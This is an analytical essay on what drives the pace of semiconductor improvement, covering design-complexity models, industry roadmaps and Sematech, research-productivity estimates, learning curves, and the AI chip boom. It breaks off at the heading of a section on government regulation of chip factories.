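*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009; journal version 2011) uses a mathematical model to show how a technology's design could limit its rate of improvement. The model represents a technology as a set of components, each with its own cost. Replacing one component also changes the cost of others that depend on it, so each change affects d components, including the one replaced.

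Innovation in the model is trial and error. Each attempt picks a component at random and draws new random costs for it and the components that depend on it. The design changes only if the new costs add up to less than the old ones.

Suppose a technology has a single component, and each attempt to improve it produces a new cost that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the current cost is c, the chance of beating it is also c, and a success lowers the cost by c/2 on average. Each attempt therefore reduces the cost by about c²/2 on average, and after t attempts the cost is roughly proportional to 1/t. Improvement gets harder as the component gets cheaper, because halving the cost also halves the chance of the next success. When d components have to change together, they must all come out cheap at once, so halving the cost divides the chance of success by 2^d, which is eight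 for three components.

The general result is

cost ∝ t^(−α), where α = 1/(γ × d*).

Here γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of one component, and d* is the design complexity, which equals d if every component affects the same number of others. If γ × d* is 1, each doubling of the number of attempts halves the cost. If the product is 3, each doubling lowers the cost by about 20 percent, a typical figure in studies of manufacturing. The total number of components does not affect α.

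In most real designs, some components affect many others and some affect few. In that case, d* depends on the smallest group of parts whose joint redesign could make each component cheaper. The component for which this group is largest is the bottleneck, and the size of its group is d*. The cost of a design with one bottleneck drops suddenly after long pauses, while the cost of a design with several equally bad bottlenecks falls more smoothly. A steady trend can therefore arise without coordination, as Kelly supposed, and so can a stepped trend like the one Burg and Ausubel found.

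The formula relates cost to the number of attempts, while Moore's law describes change over time. For the cost to fall exponentially over time, the number of attempts has to grow exponentially. If the total doubles every two years, the cost halves every two years when γ × d* is 1 and every six years when it is 3. The pace therefore depends both on the design, which determines how much each doubling lowers the cost, and on people, who decide how soon the next doubling comes.

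Basnet and Magee tested the central prediction, that technologies whose parts interact more improve more slowly. They had no direct measure of interaction for most of their 27 technologies, so they counted six words in patents that tend to signal it, such as "prevent", which often introduces an unwanted side effect. Technologies with lower counts tended to improve faster. The correlation between the rate of improvement and the inverse of the count was 0.56 (p = 0.002), which accounts for a little under a third of the variation. The measure is crude, since inventors also use such words for other purposes, but the result supports the model.

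Basnet and Magee also cite a physical reason to expect chips to improve quickly. The engineer Daniel Whitney pointed out that chips process information at very low power, so designers can keep one part from disturbing another. Designers of machines that handle a lot of power, such as engines, have to match the parts closely and deal with heat and other side effects. This is a better explanation than Kelly's for the slow progress of aeroplanes. It may also help explain why processor speed stalled. Once Dennard scaling ended, density, voltage, speed and heat became much harder to change separately, which in the model would mean a larger d and slower improvement.

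The model simplifies a great deal. Real engineers learn from earlier attempts instead of drawing at random, and they sometimes rearrange the whole design. Researchers have no good way to measure γ separately. Because costs in the model can fall indefinitely towards zero, it does not predict when a trend should stop.

### What the technology fixes and what it leaves open

Kelly concedes that people can change the slope of the line. The cost of moving data over long distances in the United States, for example, halved every 79 months until deregulation around 1993, and every 12 months once optical fibre and competition had arrived. Over ten years, the slower rate cuts the cost by a factor of about three, and the faster one by about a thousand. A theory that allows both rates is of little help to anyone who needs to know when a dangerous computation will become affordable.

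Kelly still thought nobody could stop the trend by persuading the industry to abandon it, because a single maverick could keep going and restart the competition. His argument was more plausible when a small laboratory could make an advanced chip. By 2002, as Tuomi noted, a new factory already cost $2 billion, and a maverick now needs investors and suppliers who have not abandoned the trend either.

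Even if people can change the rate of progress, this view explains why gains come as percentages of what engineers have already achieved, and why technologies that receive similar effort improve at different rates. Expectations and money alone do not explain either pattern. Nor do they explain why some kinds of progress ended when everyone involved wanted them to continue, as this view does. After about 2005, for example, chip makers had strong commercial reasons to keep raising clock speeds at the old rate, but none found a way to do it.

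## The view that the industry sets the pace through shared targets

Carver Mead said in 1992 that Moore's law was "about human belief", because people put their energy into what they think is possible. Moore said in 1996 that the trend had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because everyone in the industry knew that a company that did not keep to the trend would fall behind. *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"* (Schaller, 1996) quotes both remarks.

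On this view, chip makers keep to a schedule because each expects the others to, and they could keep to a different one if expectations changed. The best test comes from the 1990s, when new nodes began to arrive every two years instead of every three, shortly after American chip makers set out to shorten the interval.

### Belief and calculation

Mead meant a belief that calculation could support. By his account, Moore's forecast gave engineers permission to believe that chips would keep improving, and some of them, including Mead, then calculated whether this was possible. By 1972 there was a full analysis of how transistors would behave as they shrank. Its results persuaded others to start work on generations of chips that nobody yet knew how to make. Battery makers may have had no comparable calculation, which would explain why wishing for a two-year doubling did so little for batteries.

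Customers also came to rely on the trend. Nathan Myhrvold, then a research director at Microsoft, counted the lines of code in successive versions of the company's programs. Its version of the Basic programming language grew from 4,000 lines in 1975 to about 500,000 in 1995, and Word grew from 27,000 lines in 1982 to about 2 million. Programmers wrote for the computers they expected people to own, and the larger programs gave people a reason to buy those computers. The figures give doubling times of about 2.9 years for Basic and 2.1 for Word, no faster than the chips, although Myhrvold concluded that software had outgrown Moore's law.

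### Why chip makers need a common date

To move to a new node, a fab has to make finer lines, which takes a new lithography machine, a coating that responds to its light, and new equipment for etching and inspection. Different companies supply these things, and each needs years to develop its part. The historian Cyrus Mody explains in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* that a change to one step affects the firms responsible for the steps before and after it, so the industry has to plan changes long before the chips that need them exist. Yet these firms cannot fully see what the others are doing.

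If a company that makes the coating has a new product ready before the matching lithography machine, nobody can use it and it earns nothing. If the product is late, a rival takes the orders. The best date to aim for is therefore the one when everyone else will be ready, and the other suppliers reason the same way. Many dates could work, as long as everyone expects the same one. Companies can use a well-known trend such as Moore's law to settle on a date without revealing their plans.

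A node can easily be late even when companies have agreed on a date. If it depends on twenty new parts, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of being ready on time, there is only a 12 percent chance that all twenty will be (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Companies therefore benefit from a more detailed plan that shows early which part is likely to delay the rest.

Mody adds that chip makers came to depend more on outsiders, partly because of Moore. Fairchild and Intel kept their researchers close to the factory floor, where they could turn results into products within months, and Intel left long-range research to companies such as IBM and RCA. Intel's success encouraged other chip makers to do the same, and more of the long-range work passed to equipment makers, universities, research consortia and governments.

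The historian David Brock compares Moore's law to an act of the US Congress. He thinks the industry's leading institutions have in effect legislated that the trend should continue, because it helps them to coordinate. Brock wrote that it "has not and will not happen of its own accord". If the market for microprocessors disappeared, chip makers would lose the money and the motive to improve them.

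Competition enforces Moore's law in the industry, much as courts enforce the laws Congress passes. Mody argues that even chief executives, who seem free to choose another schedule, are largely locked in because they believe their partners and competitors are. Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, similarly describes companies up to the 1980s keeping to the timetable because they feared their rivals would, even though a different one might have been more profitable if everyone had adopted it. So an industry can set its own pace even when no one in it can change that pace alone.

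Memory chip makers around 1980 could lose their lead by missing the schedule. Costs fell quickly as production grew, so the first company to sell a new generation could undercut those that followed. For the 64-kilobit generation, most American companies tried out techniques meant for the next one and ran into delays. Japanese companies improved their existing designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. By 1983 they had three-quarters of the world DRAM market. Without foreign competitors, the American delays would probably have held up the whole generation. The Americans lost their lead by attempting too much at once, so even without a published roadmap, companies could lose to competitors by being too ambitious as well as too slow.

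### Sematech and the roadmaps

The losses to Japan led US chip makers to coordinate more formally. In 1987, after a US defence advisory board warned that the decline of American chip making could threaten national security, fourteen US companies formed a research consortium called Sematech. The Defense Department paid about half of Sematech's budget of roughly $200 million a year. A 1984 law had partly exempted such consortia from antitrust rules, which might otherwise have prevented competitors from planning together.

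According to *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996), Sematech's members paid it 1 percent of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and lent it about 220 of its 400 technical staff. One of its first priorities was to reduce the width of the lines on a chip from 800 to 250 nanometres. It soon began to support its members' suppliers. In 1991, about $130 million of its $233 million budget went to projects with equipment makers, up from less than $30 million two years earlier. Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that Sematech was handing out grants instead of developing better manufacturing processes.

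In 1992 Sematech adopted a plan that put new emphasis on shortening the time between chip generations, and the US industry published its first national roadmap. Chip makers and their suppliers listed the technologies that the next generations would need, agreed on dates, and identified "showstoppers", problems that would delay everything else unless they got more work. In the 1994 edition, a central assumption was that Moore's law would continue. Companies thus used the past trend to choose targets and then worked to meet them, which extended the trend.

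The effort soon became international. Federal funding for Sematech ended in fiscal 1996, and by 2002 five of its thirteen corporate members were foreign. After 1997 the national roadmap became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which industry associations in the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan drew up together.

### From three-year to two-year nodes

From the 1970s to the mid-1990s, a new node arrived about every three years. The interval then shortened to about two years. If the roadmaps caused this change, chip makers should have followed the roadmaps' dates. The table, compiled from Flamm's 2004 account and the later *Measuring Moore's Law*, compares the plans with what happened.

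| Roadmap | Planned interval between nodes | What chip makers did |
|---|---|---|
| US, 1994 | Three years | Introduced the 250 nm node a year early |
| US, 1997 | Two years from 250 nm to 180 nm | Introduced 180 nm in 1999, about two years after 250 nm |
| International, 1999 | Return to a longer cycle | Introduced 130 nm in 2001, two years after 180 nm |
| International, 2000 | Two years, then three after 2005 | Intel kept to about two years until 2014 |

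In three of the four cases, leading chip makers moved faster than the plan. Moore was still talking of three-year generations in 1996, when the move to shorter ones was already under way. If belief in a published date determined the pace, nodes would have kept arriving every three years. Companies seem to have treated the roadmap's date as the latest acceptable one and tried to beat it. Supporters of the industry view can reply that Sematech had told its suppliers since 1992 that it wanted new generations sooner, so their real expectations differed from the printed schedule. That may be true, but it is hard to test because those expectations do not appear in any document.

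In 2004, Flamm was cautious about the cause. The roadmap process may have helped by organising the work, or announcing new targets may have been enough to convince suppliers that the cycle was about to speed up. Flamm thought it might be impossible to separate the two effects. Growing competition from South Korea and Taiwan would also have given American companies a reason to hurry, even without the roadmap. In *Measuring Moore's Law*, Flamm gives coordination more credit and writes that it "apparently succeeded" in raising the pace for more than a decade. Flamm had consulted for Sematech in the meantime, which is a reason to give the earlier doubts some weight.

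The later work also contains evidence for another explanation, that Intel led the industry to two-year nodes. Intel stopped making DRAM in 1985 and fell behind in manufacturing. It reached the 800-nanometre node in 1991, three years after the DRAM makers. To catch up, it adopted new nodes every two years while the rest of the industry still took three. By 1995 it was one year behind, and by 1997 it was level. Moving quickly is easier for a company that is behind, since others have already solved the main problems and the equipment is on sale. But Intel kept the same pace after it reached the front. The industry moved to two-year nodes at about the time Intel, a large company already used to that pace, joined the leaders. Nobody can date the move precisely enough to settle the matter. Early roadmaps put it in 1995, and those published after 2004 put it in 1998.

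Whatever caused the faster cycle, its effect was large. Intel went from 250 nanometres in 1997 to 14 nanometres in 2014, eight nodes in 17 years. At three years per node, it would have reached 14 nanometres in 2021. If each node doubles density, chips in 2014 were about five times as dense as they would have been on the slower schedule. With the smaller gains Intel reported for most of these nodes, they were about three times as dense. But if Intel would have met the same obstacles after 14 nanometres anyway, the faster cycle only meant that it met them seven years earlier.

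Two-year nodes explain only part of the fall in chip prices in the late 1990s. Flamm calculated in 2004 that they would make the cost of a component fall by about 41 percent a year instead of 30 percent, if designers also kept finding ways to save space. But the quality-adjusted prices of both memory chips and Intel's processors fell by more than 60 percent a year in that period. Flamm attributed much of the difference to temporary causes, such as fiercer competition, swings in demand and shorter product lives, and correctly predicted that such rapid falls would not last.

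### Sematech and research spending

Irwin and Klenow asked whether Sematech had raised or lowered its members' spending on research and development. A company may spend too little on research that also helps its competitors, and a consortium can commit all its members to spend more. This would justify a government subsidy. If instead the members had each been paying for the same research, the consortium would let them do it once and share the results. Their spending should then fall, and they would have a good reason to cooperate without public money.

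Sharing research could save members a lot of money. Suppose a dollar of Sematech's research is worth θ dollars of a member's own research. If fourteen equal members each pay 1 percent of sales and the government matches every dollar, Sematech's research replaces 14 × 2 × θ = 28θ percent of sales that each member would otherwise have spent on research. After the 1 percent fee, a member's total spending falls by (28θ − 1) percent of sales, so each member saves money if a dollar of joint research is worth more than about four cents of its own. The calculation generously assumes that Sematech's research can fully replace a company's own.

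Irwin and Klenow measured the effect using the accounts of 71 US chip companies from 1970 to 1993. They compared research spending as a share of sales at Sematech members and non-members, after allowing for each company's age, past spending and lasting differences from other companies, and for industry-wide changes each year. Sematech appeared to reduce its members' spending by about $300 million a year. If it had only committed them to do more research, their spending could have risen by at most the roughly $100 million they contributed.

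This only weakly supports the idea of sharing. The sample included only six of the fourteen founding members, and companies chose whether to join. The method also compares members with non-members, whose own spending Sematech may have changed. *SEMATECH Revisited*, a later assessment of the consortium, describes the estimated effect as small and only marginally significant. Irwin and Klenow also asked the members directly. Of the five that replied, three reported no effect on their research budgets, and two said they had been able to spend less.

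Lower spending also doesn't show that chips improved faster. The members may have gained the same knowledge for less money, and the data end before two-year nodes began. The study is better evidence that coordination can avoid waste than that it can change the pace.

### A forecast that people kept revising

People have repeatedly redefined Moore's law. This made Kelly's version untestable, and it also makes the prophecy look more successful than it was. Mody thinks the law lasted fifty years partly because people kept restating it, and Mack makes a similar point in IEEE Spectrum.

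The history supports this. The chart Moore presented with his 1975 revision contained no chips from 1965 to 1968, because he was plotting the most complex chips that manufacturers could make and none from those years came close to that limit. In 1977 Robert Noyce, who co-founded Intel with Moore, reprinted the chart for a wider audience with a label that suggested it covered chips in general, and growth appeared to have continued without a break. Attention later moved to DRAM and then to microprocessors. Even for DRAM alone, the rate depended on the measure. The capacity of a chip doubled about every 18 months, while the number of transistors per square millimetre doubled about every 26.

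Moore later recalled that nobody had planned a business around the 1975 forecast. If so, belief in the law can hardly explain the progress of its first decade or more, and other causes must have been enough to sustain a rapid pace. People in the industry commonly equated its pace with Moore's law by the mid-1980s, so the forecast could have become self-fulfilling only from about then.

This objection is much weaker against the roadmaps. Their editors wrote down dates and dimensions in advance, so anyone can check whether companies met them.

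### Intel and the law

Brock's comparison with legislation suggests an agreement among many parties, while the historian Christophe Lécuyer sees the law more as a tool of one company. In *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), Lécuyer argues that Moore designed the law to drive development at Fairchild and Intel, sell their chips and defeat their competitors. Intel could not sustain exponential improvement unless other companies developed the necessary materials and machines, so Moore and his closest associates promoted the law throughout the industry. They also established the national and international roadmaps to set the direction and timing of other companies' work. In Lécuyer's view, skilful management of the roadmaps helped Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s.

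This fits the evidence from the 1990s fairly well. A company that wanted a new node every two years needed its suppliers to keep the same schedule, and it could persuade them more easily with a roadmap backed by the whole industry than with its own request. It fits less well with Moore's recollection that nobody paid attention to the forecast in 1975, although he could have used it inside his own company before outsiders took it seriously. Intel's influence also does not explain why the published schedules were so often slower than its own. If Intel controlled the roadmaps, it either failed to get its preferred dates into them or saw some advantage in surprising its competitors.

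Lécuyer and Brock agree that people set the pace, but they disagree about how many would have to change their minds to alter it. Brock holds that most of the leading institutions would have to agree, while Lécuyer holds that the dominant company's decisions matter most and that trouble there could slow everyone who plans around it.

### When the targets stopped working

Two failures in the 2010s show the limits of shared targets. One was the planned move from 300-millimetre to 450-millimetre wafers, which the industry in 2005 expected to make when it reached the 22-nanometre node. Chip makers had a strong reason to want the larger wafers, because earlier increases in wafer size had kept costs down. Intel adopted that node in 2012, as Flamm reports, but the larger wafers had not arrived by 2020.

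Intel then fell behind its two-year schedule. Since 2007 it had advertised a "tick-tock" cycle, with a new node one year and a new processor design the next. After the 14-nanometre node of 2014, its next node took about five years, and Intel acknowledged the end of tick-tock in its 2016 annual report. It had promised the schedule to customers and investors, and had strong commercial reasons to keep it. Suppliers can use a shared target to plan when to be ready, but setting one doesn't ensure that anyone will solve the engineering problems in time.

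The international roadmap was ending in the same years. Flamm dates its last official edition, which was incomplete, to 2012, and mentions reports that Intel and others withdrew at about that time. Others date its end to 2016, when the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems replaced it. Since the reported withdrawals came before Intel's delay, poorer coordination may have contributed to the delay. But TSMC was reportedly making a "10-nanometre" chip for Apple in volume by early 2017, with a process that many in the industry considered half a generation ahead of Intel's. Both companies had lost the common roadmap, so Intel's longer delay probably had more to do with its own problems.

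Companies still have shared schedules to plan around, including imec's and the new international roadmap. Far fewer companies now make the most advanced chips, so a supplier can also learn much of what it needs from the plans of TSMC and a few others. Mack expected coordination to become harder as progress came to depend on adding new functions to chips, such as sensors. Smaller transistors had given every company the same goal, but companies cannot tell from one profitable addition what the next should be.

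Today's schedules are also much less demanding, since imec expects density to grow far more slowly than it did in the 1990s. If the industry view is right, such a schedule could make the slowdown worse, because a supplier that expects the next node to be late has little reason to have its own part ready early. What happened from 1999 to 2001 makes this less likely, at least for companies that can go faster. The roadmap then called for a slower cycle, and chip makers ignored it because each could gain customers by being early. A voluntary timetable meant to slow chips down would face the same difficulty.

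## Whether more money and effort make chips improve faster

Companies must pay people to meet a schedule, so the pace of improvement may depend on how much the industry spends. If people set the pace, a company with enough money should be able to raise it, and a fall in research or sales would delay cheap computing. But if each technology improves at its own rate, extra spending should make little difference, and companies spend more on research mainly because growing sales let them.

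### Research effort since 1971

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They start from a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

Research productivity is the yearly improvement per researcher. Many models of economic growth assume that it is constant. If so, a fixed number of researchers would keep chips improving exponentially, and doubling their number would permanently double the growth rate.

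Bloom's team measured growth by the number of transistors on a processor, which they treated as growing at a steady 35 percent a year (continuously compounded, ln 2 / 2, or 41 percent from one year to the next). To measure effort, they divided the combined research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip equipment by the average income of university graduates. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, which rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since the growth rate stayed the same, research productivity fell by 6.8 percent a year, and the industry had to double its effort about every ten years to stay on Moore's law.

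The figure of 18 depends on whose spending is counted. In the 2017 version of the paper, weighting each company's research by the semiconductor share of its patents gives an 8-fold rise, and a broader count gives a 26-fold rise. For Intel alone the rise is 347-fold, but Intel was a young company in 1971 and did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research, so this mostly measures how much Intel grew.

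Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the paper, calls it odd to treat exponential growth as the normal case. After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense, so the next doubling would add about 32 million times as much density as the first did, with some 25 times as many researchers. Measured by density added per researcher, research has become far more productive. But someone who wants to know when a computation will be a thousand times cheaper cares about ratios, and each further doubling has taken more research than the last.

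*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) disputes the wider claim about the economy. It finds that companies get more patents per unit of research than they used to, and that their growth has weakened for reasons their patents do not explain. Because the paper measures patents rather than chip density, it does not overturn the result for chips, but it does give a reason to doubt that a slowing industry always lacks research.

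The bigger difficulty for a planner is that Bloom's calculation is accounting and cannot show what caused what. It holds growth constant, so research productivity has to fall by the same factor that research effort rises. The same numbers would appear if the technology set the pace and companies spent a fixed share of their growing sales on research.

### What would happen if effort stopped growing

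Bloom and colleagues also discuss a model in which research gets harder as the technology improves:

growth rate = α × A^(−β) × S

Here A is the density of chips, S is research effort, α is a constant, and β measures how quickly research gets harder as density rises. For density to keep growing at a constant rate, effort has to grow β times as fast as density. Effort grew by 6.8 percent a year and density by 35 percent, so β is about 0.2, and each doubling of density lowers research productivity by about 13 percent. For the US economy as a whole, β is 3.4. Each doubling therefore made research harder by much less for chips than for the whole economy, and effort had to rise so much because density doubled so many times.

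Suppose that effort now levels off without falling. The model then gives

A(t) / A(0) = (1 + β × g × t)^(1/β)

where g is the growth rate at the start. With g at 35 percent, density rises about 14-fold in ten years instead of 32-fold, and about 80-fold in twenty years instead of 1,000-fold. The doubling time lengthens gradually from two years to about 3.4 after ten years. A freeze in research budgets would therefore slow chips noticeably within a decade but would not stop them. Ending research altogether would be different. According to the essay *Slowing Moore's Law*, factories could still make existing processes more efficient for a while, but prices would soon level off.

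The model also implies that spending more would make chips improve considerably faster. If companies suddenly doubled their effort and then let it grow at the old rate, chips would at first improve twice as fast, and that rate would slowly return to 35 percent a year. After ten years, chips would be nearly six years ahead of the old schedule.

Doubling research effort would probably less than double the rate at which chips improve. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that researchers duplicate one another's work and that talent runs short, especially if the number of researchers doubles within a year. They also tested a version of their model in which growth depends on effort raised to the power of 3/4. In that version, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by 68 percent, and doubling the growth rate takes about 2.5 times the effort.

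### Calendar time or experience

Companies also improve their products by making them. The learning curve, which ties cost to the total made so far, is also called Wright's law, after the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright, who observed it in the cost of aeroplanes in 1936. It competes with a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year:

Moore's law: cost = B × e^(−mt)

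Wright's law: cost = B × x^(−w)

Here t is time, x is the total number of units made so far, and B, m and w are constants that differ between technologies. If Moore's version is right, buying more chips does not change how fast they improve.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared Wright's law, Moore's law and several other formulas on 62 technologies, from beer and aluminium to transistors and DRAM, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They fitted each formula to the data up to a given year, forecast the costs after it, and repeated this for every possible starting year. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Forecasts differed much more between technologies than between the two laws.

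The economist Devendra Sahal explained in 1979 why the two formulas might look alike. If the total made so far, x, grows exponentially at a rate g, then x is proportional to e^(gt), and Wright's formula becomes cost ∝ e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with m = w × g. Nagy's team found that output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and that the measured values of w were close to m / g. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later found the same near-tie, with both formulas usually wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts. Data of this kind cannot settle the question, because they include no large group of technologies whose output stopped growing exponentially.

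The two formulas give different predictions when sales slow. Suppose a chip costs $100, its cost falls by 20 percent with each doubling of the total made so far, and that total has been doubling every year. Cost has then also fallen by 20 percent a year, so both formulas describe the past equally well. If the total now doubles only every two years, the learning curve predicts a fall of about 11 percent a year (0.8^0.5 ≈ 0.89), while the formula based on time still predicts 20 percent. After ten years, the predicted cost is $33 under the learning curve and $11 under the formula based on time.

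The gap is wider if factories make the same number of chips each year. The total number of chips ever made then grows only six-fold in ten years, and the learning curve predicts a price of $56.

A good fit to a learning curve does not prove that experience lowers costs, because lower prices also make people buy more. The economist William Nordhaus used a small model to show how misleading the fit can be. Suppose that costs fall by 10 percent a year regardless of output, that each 1 percent cut in price raises sales by 2 percent, and that demand grows by another 10 percent a year for other reasons. Output then grows by about 30 percent a year. A plot of cost against output will show costs falling by about 20 percent per doubling, which is an ordinary learning curve, even though production experience did nothing to lower them.

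### What wartime factories show about experience

Economists were able to separate the two explanations by studying production in the Second World War. The US armed forces ordered weapons because of events on the battlefield, so low prices did not cause the orders. Output also rose steeply and then fell, instead of growing exponentially over time. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and cut production sharply by the following spring, yet the hours of work per car kept falling.

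In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) assembled three sets of wartime records and estimated how much of the fall in cost was associated with experience of making a product and how much with the passage of time. The table shows the effect of doubling experience, calculated from their estimates with the date held constant.

| Wartime data | Fall in cost per doubling of experience | Share of the total fall due to the calendar |
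|---|---|---|
| Hours of work per ship, aircraft or vehicle | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of more than 500 military products | 4% | 60% |
| War Department contract prices | 7% | 54% |

The version published in 2022, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, concludes that experience and outside progress mattered to a roughly similar degree. If they mattered equally, the price of the $100 chip would still fall by about 15 percent a year after sales slowed, reaching $19 in ten years, so a fall in demand would delay cheap chips but not stop them.

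The equal split is only a rough estimate because it depends on how much of each product factories had already made before the records began. Some plausible assumptions raise the share attributed to the passage of time to about 70 percent. For contract prices, the effect of experience disappears if each branch of the War Department has its own time trend, although the estimate is then too imprecise to rule out an effect. Lafond and colleagues also had no monthly figures for research spending on each product, so some of what they count as experience may be research that grew along with production.

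American factories in wartime mostly mass-produced weapons to fixed designs, while chip makers keep moving to new nodes and have to relearn much of the work. The economists Irwin and Klenow, who later studied Sematech, looked at seven generations of DRAM. Lafond and colleagues report that the pair found experience carrying over from one generation to the next in only two. Knowledge did pass readily between companies, including companies in different countries. Selling more of today's chips may therefore make them cheaper for everyone without bringing the next node much closer.

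A factory's productivity may depend on the pressure it is under as well as its total output. In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki used newly digitised records of wartime aircraft production and found that government orders raised productivity mostly in plants already short of capacity.

### IBM's disks

IBM is the best-known example of a company deciding to improve its technology faster. It had let the density of its disks rise by about 25 percent a year until competitors with smaller drives began to improve more quickly in the 1980s. In 1990, according to The Technium, IBM ordered that density grow by 60 percent a year. Over ten years, that rate multiplies density by about 110, compared with about 9 at 25 percent. Competitors responded, research spending rose across the industry, and by the late 1990s density was more than doubling every year.

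Grochowski and Halem (2003), in *Technological impact of magnetic hard disk drives on storage systems*, give the same three rates but connect the changes to new technologies. The first was the magnetoresistive head, a sensor whose electrical resistance changes in a magnetic field. It gives a much stronger signal than the older coil of the same size, so it can read smaller marks on the disk. IBM introduced it in a disk drive in 1990, the year of the order. According to the Computer History Museum, IBM had already used the effect in a shop-till reader in 1975 and a tape drive in 1984.

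The dates alone don't separate the effect of the order from that of the new head. IBM's managers may have set a higher target because their engineers could now reach it. StorageNewsletter also puts growth at 50 percent a year until 1971 and attributes the slower rate after that to maturing technology, which makes 25 percent look less like a free choice. Still, IBM had paid for years of work on the head, and competition gave the company a strong reason to put it into products.

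The faster growth did not last. Grochowski and Halem expected it to slow, and The Register's *Kryder's law craps out* (2014) warned that storage might stop getting cheaper. Disks held between 35 and 70 billion bits per square inch when Grochowski and Halem wrote, and a trillion in 2014. That is growth of roughly 30 percent a year, not far above the rate IBM had abandoned in 1990.

Mark Kryder of Seagate guessed that a company could double the growth rate of density with less than double the research money. Bloom's basic equation would require exactly double, and the version that accounts for duplicated work would require about 2.5 times as much. The 1990s surge makes Kryder's guess conceivable for a few years when a good new technology is nearly ready, but the guess is a poor guide to what a decade of higher spending would achieve.

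### ASML and the two bets of 2012

In 2012, Intel, TSMC and Samsung tried more directly to buy progress. They bought shares in ASML, the Dutch company that develops EUV machines, and promised about €1.4 billion for its research. They wanted the money to speed up the development of EUV lithography and of machines for 450-millimetre wafers.

EUV reached volume production around 2019, but the larger wafers never did. ASML paused work on them in 2013 because its customers' demand had become uncertain. Since the companies did not keep trying, the wafers are weak evidence that money cannot solve a hard technical problem. They do show that a large initial payment does not guarantee lasting demand for the result.

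It is also unclear how much the payments helped EUV. ASML had been developing the technology for years, and there is no similar unfunded project to compare it with. EUV does show that a technology can improve a great deal before anyone sells products made with it. Funk and Magee (2014), cited by Lafond and colleagues, found the same in other technologies. Wright's law doesn't account for this early progress, because cumulative output is still close to zero when it happens.

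### The AI boom since 2023

If money sets the pace, the rush to buy AI chips should have sped up progress. Computing power per dollar rose by 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, compared with about 30 percent in the long run, but much of that gain came from a single change of chip generation. Transistor density is growing more slowly than before, and on imec's roadmap it doubles only about every seven years.

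Bloom's model does not predict such a sharp slowdown. Even if research effort had stopped growing in 2014, when the data end, density would still be doubling about every 3.6 years in 2026. Either effort has fallen a long way, which is hard to believe during a boom, or shrinking transistors has become harder much faster than it did before 2014. The second explanation supports the view that the technology has limits of its own. Growth in transistor counts, the measure Bloom's team used, has slowed much less, partly because designers can add more silicon to a package.

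A learning curve fits the price figures better. If the total computing power of the AI chips sold so far grows as fast as quarterly sales, 2.5-fold a year, it doubles about 1.3 times a year. If each doubling cuts costs by 20 percent, a dollar would buy 34 percent more computing power each year, which is between the long-run rate and the recent one. But the calculation is partly circular, because better chips are one reason the computing power sold has grown so fast.

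It is also early to judge whether the boom has made chips improve faster. Buyers' money goes first to the sellers' profits and to suppliers of memory and packaging, and only some of it pays for research on new transistors. EUV took about seven years to go from the 2012 investments to volume production. If other projects take as long, research funded by profits from 2023 and 2024 will not affect chips until about 2030. For now, the boom is stronger evidence that more money increases the number of chips made than that it speeds up their improvement.

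### AI systems that design chips

AI could add to research effort by doing some of the engineers' work, because Bloom's equation counts an AI system that does a researcher's job as another researcher. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that if falling returns per researcher are the main obstacle to growth, the remedy is to add many more researchers. In the model with β at 0.2, raising the growth of effort from 7 to 14 percent a year would eventually make density double every year. EIG doubts that falling returns are the main obstacle, citing evidence from Fort and colleagues that something other than a shortage of ideas is holding companies back.

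Designing a chip takes a lot of labour. *Slowing Moore's Law* cites a 2005 study by Brown and Linden, in which hundreds of engineers worked for five years on Intel's Pentium 4, a chip with 42 million transistors. As chips became more complex, the hours needed to check each million transistors rose by 90 percent, while the hours needed to design the logic rose by only 17 percent, largely because software had automated much of the design work. Using AI to design chips therefore continues a long trend of automation, and it may save the most time in checking.

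In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and test improvements to computer code, had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's AI chips. Engineers checked the change and adopted it for a coming generation of the chip. The developers acknowledged that Google's ordinary design tools had found the same saving at a later stage. This kind of help is useful to engineers, but it falls far short of changing how fast chips improve.

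Better designs could still matter a lot for AI, since rearranging transistors produced much of the past gain in AI chip speed. An AI system can try thousands of circuits in simulation and discard the bad ones cheaply, but a new kind of transistor has to be tested in a fab, where one experiment can take weeks or months and uses expensive machines that other projects need. Until that work speeds up too, AI is more likely to raise computing power per dollar than transistor density.

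## Whether governments could slow chip progress

Governments have subsidised chip research for most of the history of Moore's law, and none has seriously tried to slow it. Sixty years of steady improvement are therefore weak evidence that chips would keep improving if governments opposed it. Gwern Branwen makes this point in an essay, *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012, since revised). *Slowing Moore's Law* concludes that states could regulate chip factories to delay computers powerful enough to simulate a human brain. Nobody has tested this directly. The closest evidence comes from accidents that interrupted production and from the export controls that the United States and its allies have imposed on China since 2022.

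### Why fabs are easier to regulate than software

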